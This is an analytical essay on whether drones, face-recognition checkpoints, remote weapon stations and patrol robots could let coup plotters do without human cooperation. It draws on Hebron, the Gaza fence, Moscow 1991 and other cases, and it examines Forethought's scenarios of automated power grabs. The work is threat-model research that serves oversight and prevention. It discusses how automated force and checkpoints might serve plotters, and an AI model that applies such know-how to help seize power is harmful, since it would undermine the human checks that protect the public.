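Capturing Maduro did not give his captors control of his government. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president within days, and most officials stayed in their posts. Plotters who capture a leader face the same problem if the constitutional successor is still free and has loyal troops.

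### Threats in place of custody

Machines that cannot arrest a leader might still make his arrest unnecessary. Two of Forethought's scenarios include no arrest. In one, a chief executive whose company has automated its factories orders his robots to build an army of tiny drones "to neutralise key military and government officials". He then declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital. In the other, combat robots surround the White House, and Forethought does not say what happens to the president.

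"Neutralise" could mean killing the officials or just frightening them. Either way, the scenario assumes an industrial base far beyond any that exists, and drones that can repeatedly find particular people in a city. But small armed drones already exist, so it is reasonable to ask what threatening officials with them could achieve.

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, from compellence, which aims to make them act. Drones would be better suited to deterrence. Officials who expect a drone attack may stay indoors, cancel meetings or leave the country. That could leave a parliament like South Korea's with too few members present to vote, so the threat of drones would be particularly useful in an executive coup.

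Forcing a leader to resign is compellence, which requires him to believe that giving in will make him safer. Suppose he thinks he has a 60% chance of dying if he refuses and a 50% chance if he resigns, because he doubts that the plotters will let a rival live. Resigning then lowers his risk of death by only ten percentage points. Captors can try to improve that bargain by offering him exile or letting him speak to his family. Plotters could also speak to him through a drone, as Ukrainian forces have done when calling on Russians to surrender, but he would still be free to use the conversation to play for time.

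Drone attacks on leaders have not removed them. In August 2018, drones carrying explosives went off near a military parade in Caracas where Maduro was speaking. He survived, had suspects arrested, and stayed in power for more than seven years. In November 2021, a drone attack hit the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, who appeared on television within hours to call for calm. Both attacks were small, and their targets may have thought the worst was over. No leader has faced anything like a sustained attack by thousands of accurate drones, which would be far more frightening.

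A leader who resigns under threat can retract his resignation as soon as he feels safe. Keeping him in custody gives plotters some protection against this, though it doesn't guarantee that he will resign. In Mali in August 2020, President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta announced his resignation on television within hours of being detained, saying he wanted no blood spilled to keep him in power. Mohamed Bazoum refused to resign after the 2023 coup in Niger, and two years later he was still detained and still considered himself president. Mikhail Gorbachev also refused to hand over his powers in August 1991, when plotters cut him off at his holiday home in Crimea. They announced that he was ill, and his vice president claimed the office.

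That announcement was an attempt to make the takeover look legal, which is the hardest thing to achieve by threats. The appearance of legality comes from other people, such as a vice president who takes the oath, judges who accept it and officials who carry on with their work. Plotters can threaten them too, but each additional person they threaten may flee, speak out or refuse. And if everyone knows that a judge gave an order with an armed drone at the window, the order does little to persuade a hesitant colonel that the new government is lawful.

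Plotters can sometimes take power without detaining the leader or obtaining a signed resignation, as happened in Madagascar. President Andry Rajoelina left the country in October 2025 and did not resign. The constitutional court declared his office vacant and invited Colonel Randrianirina to act as head of state. A credible threat from drones might also have driven Rajoelina out, but the colonel would still have needed the court's ruling.

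## Running checkpoints

Checkpoints let plotters control the movement of a leader who has escaped detention and of officers who might help him. A concrete block across a bridge would stop a loyalist colonel, but it would also stop doctors, food deliveries and the plotters' own reinforcements. A checkpoint has to let most people through, so somebody has to decide who may pass.

Machines already do part of every step in that sorting, though each step still leaves work for a person beside the car.

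| Step | What machines do in real deployments | What a person on the spot still does |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the person or vehicle | Turnstiles and barriers block the way | Clears a stalled car or calms a queue |
| Establish identity | Cameras match a face to a stored record | Checks people who have no record, and passengers in the back seat |
| Question | A sentry gun's voice recognition checks a password | Asks a second question and judges the answer |
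| Search | Metal detectors screen people on foot | Opens bags, coats and car boots |
| Decide | Software shows whether the record allows passage | Corrects mistakes and makes exceptions |
| Let through, turn back or hold | A turnstile opens or stays locked | Makes an arrest, or gets a line of cars to turn round |

Searching a car is probably the hardest step to automate. Ports scan lorries with X-rays, but an officer still has to open the container if something in the image looks wrong.

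### Face recognition in Hebron

The closest thing to an automated checkpoint is in the West Bank city of Hebron, where Israeli soldiers use a face-recognition system called Red Wolf. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) pieces together how it works from residents' accounts and the testimony of an Israeli commander and two other members of the military who served there. A Palestinian who enters on foot waits in front of cameras while software compares his face with stored records. If his record allows him to pass, the soldier's screen shows green and the Palestinian goes on to the exit turnstile, sometimes without showing any papers. If his record marks him for questioning or arrest, he cannot reach the exit. The system may also deny passage to people it does not recognise.

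When the software has no record of a face, the soldier at the checkpoint links it to an identity card, and after enough visits the software can match the face without his help. The commander said his battalion held a competition to see who could enter the most new names.

Soldiers in Hebron used to telephone an operations room about each person they stopped, who could wait a very long time for the answer. Software now answers almost at once, but people still staff the checkpoints. In 2019 the United Nations counted 21 permanently staffed checkpoints in the Israeli-controlled part of the city, six of them with turnstiles, metal detectors and face recognition. That year the army gave Checkpoint 56, one of the most heavily equipped, both new screening systems and permanent staff.

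Israel has revealed little about the system. The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians* reports that the military responded to Amnesty International's findings by saying it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations". It is also unclear how much the software decides by itself. The commander said it helps the soldier standing there, but five people told Amnesty they suspected that face recognition governed who could pass. If they are right, people who are turned away may have nobody at the gate to argue with.

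Even if the commander is right, the software could matter in a coup. A guard who watches for a green light does not need to know who is in front of him or why that person is barred. In Seoul, police at the gates of the National Assembly let some lawmakers through before the vote on martial law. A guard who relied on a screen might turn a lawmaker away without realising it. The checkpoint would need as many people as before, but fewer of them would use any judgement, and whoever kept the list would decide who got through.

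### Who decides to fire

Some drivers ignore barriers, so soldiers at a checkpoint usually carry weapons. Israel and South Korea have installed remote weapon stations at fixed positions along some of their borders. These are mounted guns that a soldier aims and fires from somewhere else, out of danger.

In September 2022 the Israeli army installed a milder version in Hebron. It stands above a roadblock on Shuhada Street and can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, according to AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*. Israel National News reported that soldiers controlled it from off-site and that it would fire only the sponge-tipped bullets during the pilot stage. Michal Mor, the manufacturer's chief executive, says in Associated Press' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* that a human must select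 both the target and the ammunition, and that software then tracks the target and times the shot.

The army says the Hebron device makes inaccurate fire less likely, but residents of Al-Aroub, a refugee camp with two similar guns, say those guns fire without warning. One resident described soldiers storming the camp on the same nights that a gun was firing gas over it, so there the device was supporting soldiers on the ground. Nobody has published how many soldiers, if any, the Hebron device has replaced. It can't look inside a car, so it could replace at most the soldier who covers a colleague during the search.

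Accounts of South Korea's SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun for the border with North Korea, differ on whether it needs a human decision to fire. Human Rights Watch (2012) wrote that it can fire if a human grants the command. Velez-Green, of the Center for a New American Security, wrote that it can identify and destroy targets autonomously. Korea Peace Now (2020), a campaign group, offers a possible explanation, which is that early reports described a gun that needed an operator and later sources confirmed that it could also act alone. Both descriptions could be true, because an army can buy a gun that can fire by itself and order its soldiers not to use that ability. The gun alerts a command centre, so it needs some staff, but the number is not public. According to SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots*, the army deployed units as early as 2010, and it is uncertain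 whether any are still there.

Israel began installing remote machine guns along the Gaza fence in about 2007. According to a Defense News report from that year, quoted in an article reposted on Norman Finkelstein's website, one control centre could run up to 15 guns. The army ultimately wanted a system with no human intervention, but until it trusted its sensors and its 19- and 20-year-old operators, a commanding officer had to approve each shot. Cook (2010) described the same arrangement, and wrote that the army refused to say how many Palestinians the guns had killed but that Israeli media put the number at several dozen. When Harris (2016) visited the fence, soldiers in an observation room still controlled the gun and the camera beside it. So the guns reduced the number of soldiers at the fence, but an operator still had to agree to each shot and, at least in the early years, so did an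 officer.

The Korean and Gazan guns have a much simpler job than a guard at a checkpoint in a capital, where nearly everyone who approaches has a reason to be there. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* explains that the SGR-A1 treats anyone who enters the demilitarised zone as an enemy. In Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza*, an Israeli official justifies the Gaza guns in the same way: "Nobody has any business approaching our border fence." Stars and Stripes (2023) reports that farmers were later allowed near the fence on foot.

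### The Gaza fence on 7 October 2023

In December 2021, Israel completed a new barrier around Gaza, costing about $1.1 billion, with cameras, radar, underground sensors and remote-controlled guns. Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* reports that the army then withdrew the soldiers stationed in nearby villages and replaced some of its border units with cameras and other electronics. Observers were to watch the screens, fire the guns if necessary and call for the few troops on standby.

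On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers disabled many of the cameras and guns within minutes and broke through the fence at about 30 points. They also damaged communications, including the systems that ran the sensors on the fence. Observers whose equipment still worked reported where the attackers were and fired the remaining guns, according to Israel Defense's *Courage Under Fire*. Soldiers killed some of the attackers with these guns, but hundreds more had taken their place within minutes, according to Rubin and Morris's *How Hamas broke through Israel’s border defenses during Oct. 7 attack*. The army did not report a combined attack until 8:06 a.m., more than an hour and a half after the attack began. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostage.

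Few soldiers were in place to take over from the machines. Middle East Eye cites reports, based on Israeli security sources, that 767 soldiers were at the border that morning. The army's own inquiries give figures for two sites.

| Place | Defenders at the start | Attackers | Arrival of relief forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Gaza border | 767 soldiers | About 5,000 | Varied |
| Nahal Oz base | 162 soldiers, 91 of them armed | About 250 at the peak | 1:30 p.m. |
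| Erez crossing and its base | Five guards at the crossing; most of a reserve platoon and administrative staff at the base | About 120 | 3:00 p.m. |

The Nahal Oz base housed some of the observers who watched the fence. Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that because it was a weekend and a holiday, the base had about half its weekday strength, and one sentry guarded the whole site. Erez was a checkpoint where people crossed between Gaza and Israel. Ynetnews' *No defense plan, and 120 terrorists took over the base* reports that its five guards locked themselves in a room 23 minutes after the attack began. Soldiers rescued them that afternoon, about nine hours later.

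Zikim, a nearby training base, did better. Its soldiers belonged to a separate command whose radios and telephones still worked. Their commander reached them, and they held the base, although seven died. They may have faced a weaker attack, so the comparison proves little by itself, but it fits the view that lost communications made the collapse worse.

Technology was only part of the failure. The army's inquiries found that its intelligence officers had misjudged Hamas for years and that the regional command had planned for about 70 attackers at worst. Miri Eisin, a former Israeli intelligence officer, told Rubin and Morris that the attackers succeeded because of their preparation, not their technology. But Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the army found its confidence in the barrier had led it to station fewer troops along the border. A later review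 judged only nine of the army's 25 inquiries thorough and reliable, and Ynetnews lists the inquiry into the defensive concept for the Gaza border among the nine. The link between the barrier and the thin garrison is therefore fairly well established, but it is far less certain that a much larger garrison would have stopped 5,000 attackers.

Loyalists are unlikely to send thousands of fighters against a checkpoint in their own capital, but plotters would also have fewer people in reserve, because they would be using machines to replace people. A remotely operated gun cannot fire if it loses its link, and its operator may not know that somebody has driven past it, whereas a soldier who loses radio contact can still stop a car. Eviatar Matania, who founded Israel's national cyber directorate, told Globes that such systems always need backups so that no single failure disables everything. The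 obvious backup for a checkpoint is a squad of soldiers nearby, and plotters would then depend on that squad too.

### A checkpoint set up overnight

Red Wolf builds on more than two decades of preparation. Israeli forces began testing biometric identification of Palestinians in 1999. In 2015 they closed most of the Israeli-controlled part of Hebron to Palestinians who were not registered residents, so the army already had a list of who could pass before it installed Red Wolf. About 33,000 Palestinians live there, and many use the same gates constantly. They have few other routes. Going around one restricted stretch of Shuhada Street turns a walk of 100 to 200 metres into about three kilometres.

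Soldiers in Hebron are close by when the technology makes a mistake. One resident told The Washington Post in 2021 that troops came to his home after his daughter dropped a teaspoon from the balcony. The false alarm frightened the family but took only a few minutes of the army's time. If plotters in a capital had to send somebody driving across the city for every false alarm, they would soon run out of people.

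At a checkpoint set up overnight, most of the people arriving would be strangers to the guards, and many would be sitting behind car windows in the dark. Drivers could turn into a side street and warn others by phone. The plotters would also have to install and test cameras, barriers and communication links without anyone noticing, or do it during the coup itself.

A president attempting an executive coup would be in a better position. His government may already hold everyone's passport photograph and run cameras that read number plates, and nobody would be surprised to see his police at a bridge. However, searching more records produces more false matches. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in every million comparisons (an invented rate), each face checked would produce an average of one false match per million records searched.

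| Records searched for each face | Average false matches per person | False matches among 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 500 wanted people | 0.0005 | 5 |
| 33,000 residents | 0.033 | 330 |
| 3 million citizens | 3 | 30,000 |

With 3 million records, each driver would match three strangers on average, so the software could not identify him. Plotters could avoid this by making drivers scan an identity card, because the software would then compare each face with only one photograph. But somebody would have to deal with drivers who had left their cards at home.

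### False matches, misunderstandings and exceptions

Checking faces only against a list of 500 wanted people keeps the number of errors low, but most alarms would still be false. If 10,000 people pass a checkpoint in a day and one of them is on the list, the guards can expect five false alarms and at most one real one. The errors would probably also be more common among some demographic groups. In tests published in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others.

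A guard can often resolve a false alarm by asking for a second document or calling the person's office. A machine working alone could detain everyone it flagged, possibly including a popular doctor, or release them all, which would make the list useless.

Drivers also misread checkpoints. One evening in March 2005, American soldiers set up a temporary roadblock near Baghdad airport to protect their ambassador's route. They fired on a car carrying Giuliana Sgrena, an Italian journalist whom kidnappers had just released, and killed Nicola Calipari, the Italian intelligence officer who had secured her freedom. American investigators concluded that the car approached fast and did not respond to a warning light. Italian investigators blamed the lack of proper warning signs and the soldiers' inexperience. Soldiers and survivors from the car could both describe the shooting, but the two governments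 never agreed on what had happened.

A robot has no life to lose, so its designers or operator could let a car come much closer than those soldiers did before it fired. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who studies autonomous weapons, told Associated Press that automated systems could reduce violence because they have better aim and no emotions. But while drivers have seen soldiers hold up a hand, most have never seen an armed robot. They may not know where to stop or whether to get out of the car, and they can't tell from its face whether it has detected them.

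Ambulances are difficult for even human guards to handle. Palestinian ambulances taking patients to hospitals in East Jerusalem usually have to stop at a checkpoint, where the crew moves the patient to a second ambulance with Israeli number plates. The transfer delays treatment but allows soldiers to check the crew and patient without letting the first ambulance through. It relies on two ambulance crews and guards who can see how ill the patient is. A machine with a fixed rule would have to let every ambulance through or stop them all.

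Israel handles another exception in Hebron, Jewish settlers, by having them use separate roads that avoid the checkpoints, so Red Wolf does not need to recognise them. Plotters could not build separate roads for their supporters overnight, and they might not know who their supporters were. A colonel on the wanted list at midnight may have joined the coup by three, and the only technician who can restart the payroll may not be on any list.

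Somebody has to change the list each time, and the plotters need to trust that person more than any single guard, because removing the president's name would let him through every gate, while a disobedient guard could let him through only one.

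## Controlling crowds

Unlike cars at a checkpoint, which a guard deals with one at a time, the people in a crowd arrive all at once, and everyone can watch what happens to those at the front. Plotters who control every bridge may still face a large crowd in a public square. Soldiers faced a crowd at South Korea's National Assembly in December 2024.

Police who want a crowd to leave usually start by standing in view and telling people what to do. If that fails, they use force in steps, perhaps shields first and then gas or batons, and stop when the crowd moves. They have to keep at least one street open so that people can leave. To make arrests, officers take hold of particular people and walk them to a van. Throughout, a commander has to judge whether the crowd is frightened, angry or merely stuck, because gas that ends one protest can start a riot at another. Plotters have an extra reason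 for restraint, because officers who have not yet chosen a side may turn against them if they see too much force.

### Tear gas from the air

Israel appears to be the first country to have dropped tear gas on protesters from drones on a wide scale (Bellingcat, *First ISIS, then Iraq, now Israel*, 2018). Lebanese television first reported the practice in mid-March 2018, when it showed such a drone at the Gaza border (Calcalist, *Israel Used Drones to Drop Tear Gas on Gaza Protesters*). On 30 March an AFP correspondent saw a drone release around ten canisters from 10 to 20 metres up, and the falling canisters injured several people (Business Standard, *Israeli drone drops tear gas on Gaza protesters*, 2018). Israeli police began using the weapon inside Israel in 2022.

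It is hard to say whether the drones made anyone leave. Israeli forces also fired live ammunition at the Gaza protests and killed about 200 people, according to the civil liberties organisation INCLO and the medical organisation Physicians for Human Rights. The protests still took place in most weeks until the end of 2019.

Indian police used drones alongside other weapons in February 2024, when thousands of farmers tried to march to Delhi to demand higher crop prices. Nagpal and Rahar (2024), in *Day of drama as farmers meet resistance at Haryana border*, counted at least 110 injured farmers at two crossings, where police used barricades, water cannon, batons and tear gas, some of it from drones. The next day, according to Sharma's *Battleground Shambhu*, police used drones to watch and gas the farmers while security personnel on the ground pushed them back. Some farmers flew kites to bring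 the drones down. The Irish Times' *Kite-flying farmers take on police drones in India protests* (2024) reports that the confrontation continued into a fourth day.

The police achieved their main aim of keeping the farmers out of Delhi, though probably mostly because of the barricades and the people behind them. The farmers then camped at the border for about 13 months. In March 2025 police officers went in, detained the leaders and cleared the camp with bulldozers.

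These accounts record canisters and injuries, but not how many people went home because of a drone. A drone has one clear advantage over a launcher on the ground, which is that it can drop gas into the middle of a crowd. But people there may run in any direction, including towards the police. Like the remotely operated device above the roadblock in Hebron, a drone can hurt people but cannot lead anyone away.

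### Loudspeakers and patrol robots

Machines can already do the first steps of crowd control, which are to be visible and give warnings. During Shanghai's lockdown in April 2022, a drone broadcast a warning to residents not to sing at their windows. Any effect it had can't be separated from that of the huge number of workers and police who enforced the lockdown on foot. When people in Shanghai protested against the restrictions that November, police officers dragged some of them onto buses.

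Singapore tested two wheeled robots in a housing estate for three weeks in 2021. The robots used cameras to look for smokers and for gatherings larger than the pandemic rules allowed, displayed messages and alerted officers. New York's police tried a robot in the Times Square subway station and withdrew it in early 2024. It could not use stairs, and officers accompanied it. In Wenzhou, in eastern China, police took a spherical robot on patrol in late 2024. The manufacturer advertises nets and tear gas for it, but the published footage shows it rolling along a shopping street beside officers.

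None of these patrols faced a hostile crowd. A robot that tells four smokers to move on relies on their belief that a police officer will come if they refuse. Several thousand people may reasonably doubt that enough officers will come, and if they do, the warning won't make them leave.

Surveillance may matter more than anything a machine does to control the crowd on the day. Police who film a protest can identify the organisers afterwards and arrest them at home one by one. This takes time, so it is much more useful to a president who has months to consolidate an executive coup than to a colonel who needs the square empty by morning.

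### Moscow, August 1991

The Soviet coup plotters of 1991 had plenty of military vehicles. On 19 August, about 4,000 soldiers drove into Moscow with 350 tanks and 300 armoured personnel carriers. The plotters had cut off Gorbachev in Crimea but failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, who reached the Russian parliament building, the White House, that morning. Muscovites built barricades around it. The Moscow Times' *The Forgotten Coup* reports that hundreds of thousands of people joined the protest, though other estimates of the crowd at the building overnight are much lower.

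Many of the soldiers did not know why they were there. ADST's *Talking to Soviet Soldiers During the 1991 Coup Attempt* (2018) describes how an American defence attaché named Cox waited until the officers were looking away, then gave the soldiers a tirade against the coup. They told him that they did not know where their officers were leading them, or why. A recollection published by the Carnegie Endowment (2011) describes Muscovites bringing food to the tank crews and putting flowers in the gun muzzles. When people at the White House heckled the crews, some soldiers got out to talk. According to The Moscow Times (2019), Yeltsin saw this from his window and ran down to read his appeal from the top of a tank.

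*The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), a paper from the US National Defense University, rejects the account these scenes suggest, in which the crowd talked the army out of the coup. It finds that only a few troops went over to Yeltsin. No general is known to have objected when Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov briefed the high command, and the tanks arrived as ordered. At a meeting on 20 August, senior officers planned an assault on the White House, and nobody there refused his part. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, later testified that he thought the plan a "dubious idea" but had not said so.

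Grachev and the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, were also negotiating privately with Yeltsin's side and promised to disobey an order to attack. That night Yazov heard a report on the size of the crowd, took Shaposhnikov's advice and told the troops to halt. On this account, the crowd deterred Yazov because an assault would have meant major bloodshed and perhaps civil war.

Others credit different people. The Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men* reports that Yeltsin praised the commanders of Alpha Group, a KGB special forces unit, and said their refusals delayed the attack from 6 p.m. to 8 p.m., then to 10 p.m., 1 a.m. and 3 a.m. Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup* reports that some American officials credited the near-defection of another general, Alexander Lebed. The same article gives a second version, in which Shaposhnikov and Grachev flatly refused to order an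 attack. That is hard to reconcile with Grachev's silence at the planning meeting, unless he changed his mind that evening. Both men had reason to encourage this heroic version, since Shaposhnikov became defence minister within days and Grachev became his deputy.

Whichever officers refused orders during the August 1991 coup in Moscow may not have done so out of conscience. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) praises the officers but points out that Soviet officers had carried out such orders before. Seven months earlier, Alpha Group had helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, in an assault that killed 14 civilians. In Moscow the officers were in their own capital, in front of the world's cameras. Two rival authorities claimed their obedience, and there was a fair chance that choosing the wrong one would lead to a trial.

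Three men died in the early hours of 21 August, in a clash that began after people trapped a column of infantry fighting vehicles near a barricaded tunnel. Troops killed one of them, Dmitry Komar, a veteran of the war in Afghanistan, as he tried to cover a vehicle's viewing slit. A journalist who was in the crowd believes the deaths horrified both sides so much that everything stopped.

### Who is left to persuade

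A crowd can feed soldiers and shame them into climbing out to talk, but it can't do this with robots. If talking to the tank crews had been what saved Yeltsin, replacing them with software would have doomed him. But Yazov would have heard the same report about the crowd if the tanks had been empty, and he would have had the same reasons to stop. Crowds can therefore still influence the person giving orders to machines, as long as that person dreads a massacre.

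The danger comes from a leader who doesn't need troops to cooperate. In the August 1991 Soviet coup attempt, KGB head Vladimir Kryuchkov, apparently the ringleader, could not mount an assault after Defense Minister Dmitry Yazov withdrew the army and, if Yeltsin was right, the KGB's own special forces balked. With autonomous machines under his personal command, Kryuchkov would not have needed the army or the special forces.

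The formula for the chance that a plot stays secret also gives the chance that nobody refuses to take part in an attack on a crowd. If each person between the leader and the first shot has a 30% chance of refusing (an invented figure), and any one refusal stops the attack, it goes ahead 12% of the time with six such people, 49% with two and 70% with one. These figures understate the chance of an attack if the leader can replace an officer who refuses.

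The operators of teleoperated machines can still refuse orders, but plotters can isolate them and keep them working. Isolating ordinary troops takes them out of action. When officers loyal to the Soviet coup plotters confined some soldiers to their barracks to keep them from defecting, the coup had fewer troops.

Rulers have dealt with reluctant soldiers before by bringing in others from farther away. In May 1989, crowds in Beijing surrounded army columns on their way to Tiananmen Square and talked to the soldiers until the columns pulled back. A general who refused to lead his troops against the protesters went to prison. Two weeks later the army returned, with units from across the country, and shot its way into the city, killing at least several hundred people. The possibility that soldiers will refuse is therefore unreliable protection when a government has time to find others. People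 plotting to seize power rarely have two weeks, but with obedient machines they would not need to look for willing troops.

Spreading control of the robots among several people, as Forethought proposes, would preserve some of the check that exists when soldiers and police can refuse to use force against a crowd. A law could require two officers from different chains of command to approve any use of force against civilians, and make both liable to prosecution if the order was unlawful. The crowd could then prevent the use of force by persuading either officer to refuse.

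### What happens after the shooting

Plotters who are willing to shoot protesters cannot be sure whether doing so will shrink or enlarge the crowd the next day. *How State and Protester Violence Affect Protest Dynamics* (Steinert-Threlkeld, Chan and Joo, 2022) tested how violence affects protest size, using photographs from Twitter. The photographs came from 42.6 million geolocated tweets posted during periods of protest in Hong Kong, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain and Venezuela. Neural networks identified protest images, scored the violence by the state and by protesters from 0 to 1, and counted faces to estimate the size of each protest. The analysis covered 24 cities, day by day.

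The researchers conclude that mild state violence makes the next day's protest larger, while severe state violence or any violence by protesters makes it smaller. They suggest that people expect a certain amount of harm before they go out. If the police are gentler than expected, bystanders join, and anger brings out more people. If the police are much more brutal than expected, fear keeps people at home. The method relies on pictures that people post, which makes it weak after a massacre. Frightened people may also stop posting, and an internet outage would look the same in the data as an empty street.

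The wider literature is divided. *Backlash*, a preliminary draft by Ritter, Sun and Tyson (2025), reviews 91 articles, most published in leading political science journals between 2004 and 2023.

| Outcome studied | Articles | More resistance or less support | Less resistance, or support that holds or rises | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest and other dissent | 58 | 35 (60%) | 15 (26%) | 8 (14%) |
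| Public opinion | 33 | 19 (58%) | 14 (42%) | 0 |

The 60% is a share of articles, not the chance that a given massacre will backfire. The reviewers searched for articles that used words such as "backlash" or "backfire", which may have favoured studies that found a backlash. *Collective Action Under Repressive Conditions* (Zeineddine, 2025) describes similarly mixed results, with some studies finding no effect. *Explaining political jiu-jitsu* (Sutton, Butcher and Svensson, 2014) examined governments' extreme violence against unarmed protests around the world from 1989 to 2011, and notes that even this violence backfires only sometimes.

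Ritter and colleagues also found that most of the articles treat the government as a single actor whose agents reliably carry out its orders. Only nine separated the leader who orders the repression from the police or soldiers who carry it out. This is a serious gap in the study of human armies, because it leaves out refusals like those in Moscow, but the assumption fits a government with obedient robots rather well. Replacing soldiers with robots would remove the soldiers' doubts, but presumably not any public anger at the violence.

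The kind of force also seems to matter. *The Backlash Effect of State Coercion* reports that in Chile's 2019 protests, arrests and beatings were associated with more protest, and rubber bullets with less. This suggests that machines might be able to deter crowds, because a remotely operated launcher can fire rubber bullets, though it cannot make an arrest. However, the finding is a correlation, and police may have chosen their weapons according to the kind of protest they expected. The rubber bullets also caused hundreds of eye injuries, which became a national scandal.

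Backlash can also arrive too late to stop a coup. In November 1991 Indonesian troops shot mourners and protesters at a cemetery in Dili, in occupied East Timor. *When repression backfires* describes the massacre as devastating at first but later a powerful blow to the occupation, because it began a process that led to independence. That process took about a decade. In Bolivia the police and soldiers killed 101 people during the 14 months of Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada's second presidency, and he repeatedly gave in to protesters before he resigned in October 2003. A plotter who needs to survive only the first week might accept a backlash that takes a decade, but he could not count on it being that slow.

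### Killing people and controlling them

Armed drones could probably empty a square faster than soldiers could, but they would not make anyone go to work the next morning. To control a city, its rulers need drivers to run the trains, clerks to pay salaries and shopkeepers to open their shops. Threatening these workers, like threatening a leader to make him resign, works only if obeying looks safer than refusing. A clerk who has seen a machine fire on a crowd may decide that he is safest at home, and the government then has to persuade him to come back to work.

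A massacre can suppress a protest movement, as one did in Egypt in 2013. After the army removed President Mohamed Morsi that July, his supporters protested for six weeks, and Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues describe the army's first attempts to disperse them as counterproductive. On 14 August security forces attacked the two main camps and killed at least 1,000 people. The protests never recovered, and the military has dominated the government since. But besides firepower, the generals had the support of a large part of the public, and police, judges and prison staff who were willing to detain thousands of people in the months that followed.

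Myanmar's generals took power in February 2021 with little initial resistance, then faced mass protests and a strike by civil servants, doctors and railway workers. Soldiers killed hundreds of protesters in the first two months. The shooting cleared the streets of the main cities, but it also led many survivors to take up arms. By the end of 2024 the army had lost control of large parts of the country, despite its aircraft and artillery.

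The Egyptian and Burmese generals already had ample means to kill civilians, and robots would add to those means. Robots would do much less to supply the cooperation that distinguished the two cases.

### Twenty per thousand

*Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) argues that the number of people needed to keep order in a city that opposes its rulers depends much more on the number of inhabitants than on the number of armed opponents, because a force has to protect and watch the whole population. The paper compares past operations by counting soldiers and police together.

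| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | The same ratio in a city of one million |
|---|---|---|
| United States, everyday policing | 2.3 | 2,300 |
| American zone of Germany, after October 1945 | 2.2 | 2,200 |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 5.7 | 5,700 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 6,600 |
| Malaya, 1952 | About 20 | About 20,000 |
| Northern Ireland, for more than 25 years | About 20 | About 20,000 |

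Quinlivan reported that the British had used 20 per 1,000 in two places. He did not show that hard cases require this ratio, though later writers often treat it as the requirement. He called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and warned that numbers alone do not bring success. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* argues that the ratio varies with the strategy, and that protecting and coercing a population takes more people than hunting an enemy.

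Coup plotters have used far fewer soldiers. Moscow had about nine million inhabitants in 1991, so the plotters' 4,000 soldiers amounted to fewer than 0.5 per 1,000 people. At Quinlivan's higher ratio of 20 per 1,000, they would have needed 180,000. Valencia had about 750,000 inhabitants in 1981, and the plotters there had about 2,000 soldiers, or 2.7 per 1,000, which is close to the usual ratio of police to residents in the United States.

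These forces could be small because their commanders intended only to hold a few places for a few days, while most people stayed at home and the ordinary police went on dealing with burglars and traffic. Those police belong in Quinlivan's count. In Malaya, police and special constables made up nearly two-thirds of the full-time security force, and plotters who take over a working police force gain the equivalent of these men without having to recruit them.

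The ratio begins to matter if the police stay at home or side with the protesters, because the plotters then have to replace them within days. If strikes and protests spread through the suburbs, guarding the ministries is no longer enough. Quinlivan thought an outside force needed large numbers from the start because it would lose credibility unless it quickly brought visible order to the capital. Plotters who have lost the police are in much the same position.

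Robots would somewhat reduce the number of people needed to police a city, because they don't sleep. If 20,000 officers work in three shifts, fewer than 7,000 are on duty at any time, so one robot working around the clock could replace three officers. But it would have to be able to do their work, and much of an officer's day in a restless city is spent talking to shopkeepers, breaking up fights and finding out who threw a stone.

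## Cutting or taking over broadcasts, networks and power remotely

Controlling communications looks like the easiest part of a coup to carry out without soldiers. It matters because people have to hear about a protest before they can join it, and undecided officers want to know who is winning. For most of the twentieth century this news passed through a few buildings, and plotters sent soldiers to occupy them. Governments can now take a whole country offline by giving orders to a handful of companies, and hackers have put false messages on television.

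### Why soldiers went to the radio station

Soldiers at a radio station let the plotters broadcast, kept the government from replying on air and showed who was in control. In February 1966, plotters in Ghana announced on state radio that "Kwame Nkrumah is overthrown, and the myth surrounding him is broken", according to GhanaWeb (2025). President Nkrumah, who was on a peace mission in Asia, found refuge in Guinea and from then on replied through occasional broadcasts on a station there.

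Rebels in Ghana briefly held a broadcasting station in 1983. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ghanaian council survives apparent coup attempt*, they declared the ruling council disbanded and called for the arrest of ten officers. Government forces then retook the station, and listeners heard that the council was back in charge.

Seizing telephone exchanges and power plants mainly helped plotters silence the other side. In Petrograd in 1917, the Bolsheviks occupied the telephone exchange and cut most of the lines to the Winter Palace, where ministers were trying to summon help. Plotters who controlled the electricity supply could shut down any office or transmitter that ran on it, although they needed lights and transmitters themselves.

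Someone who shuts down a transmitter from another city silences it, but he doesn't get a message to the public, and nobody sees him at the station.

### Turkey, July 2016

The Turkish plotters seized the state broadcaster, TRT, but President Erdoğan still reached the public. The pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, BuzzFeed News' *This Is What It Was Like Inside CNN Turk* and Techdirt's *This Is What It Was Like To Take Part* (2016) together give the order of events.

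| Time, 15–16 July 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly after 11 p.m. | The prime minister says that a coup is under way |
| About 20 minutes later | The plotters email a statement to journalists |
| About midnight | A plotter writes to his colleagues that private television stations "must be silenced" |
| 12:13 a.m. | A TRT presenter reads out the plotters' declaration |
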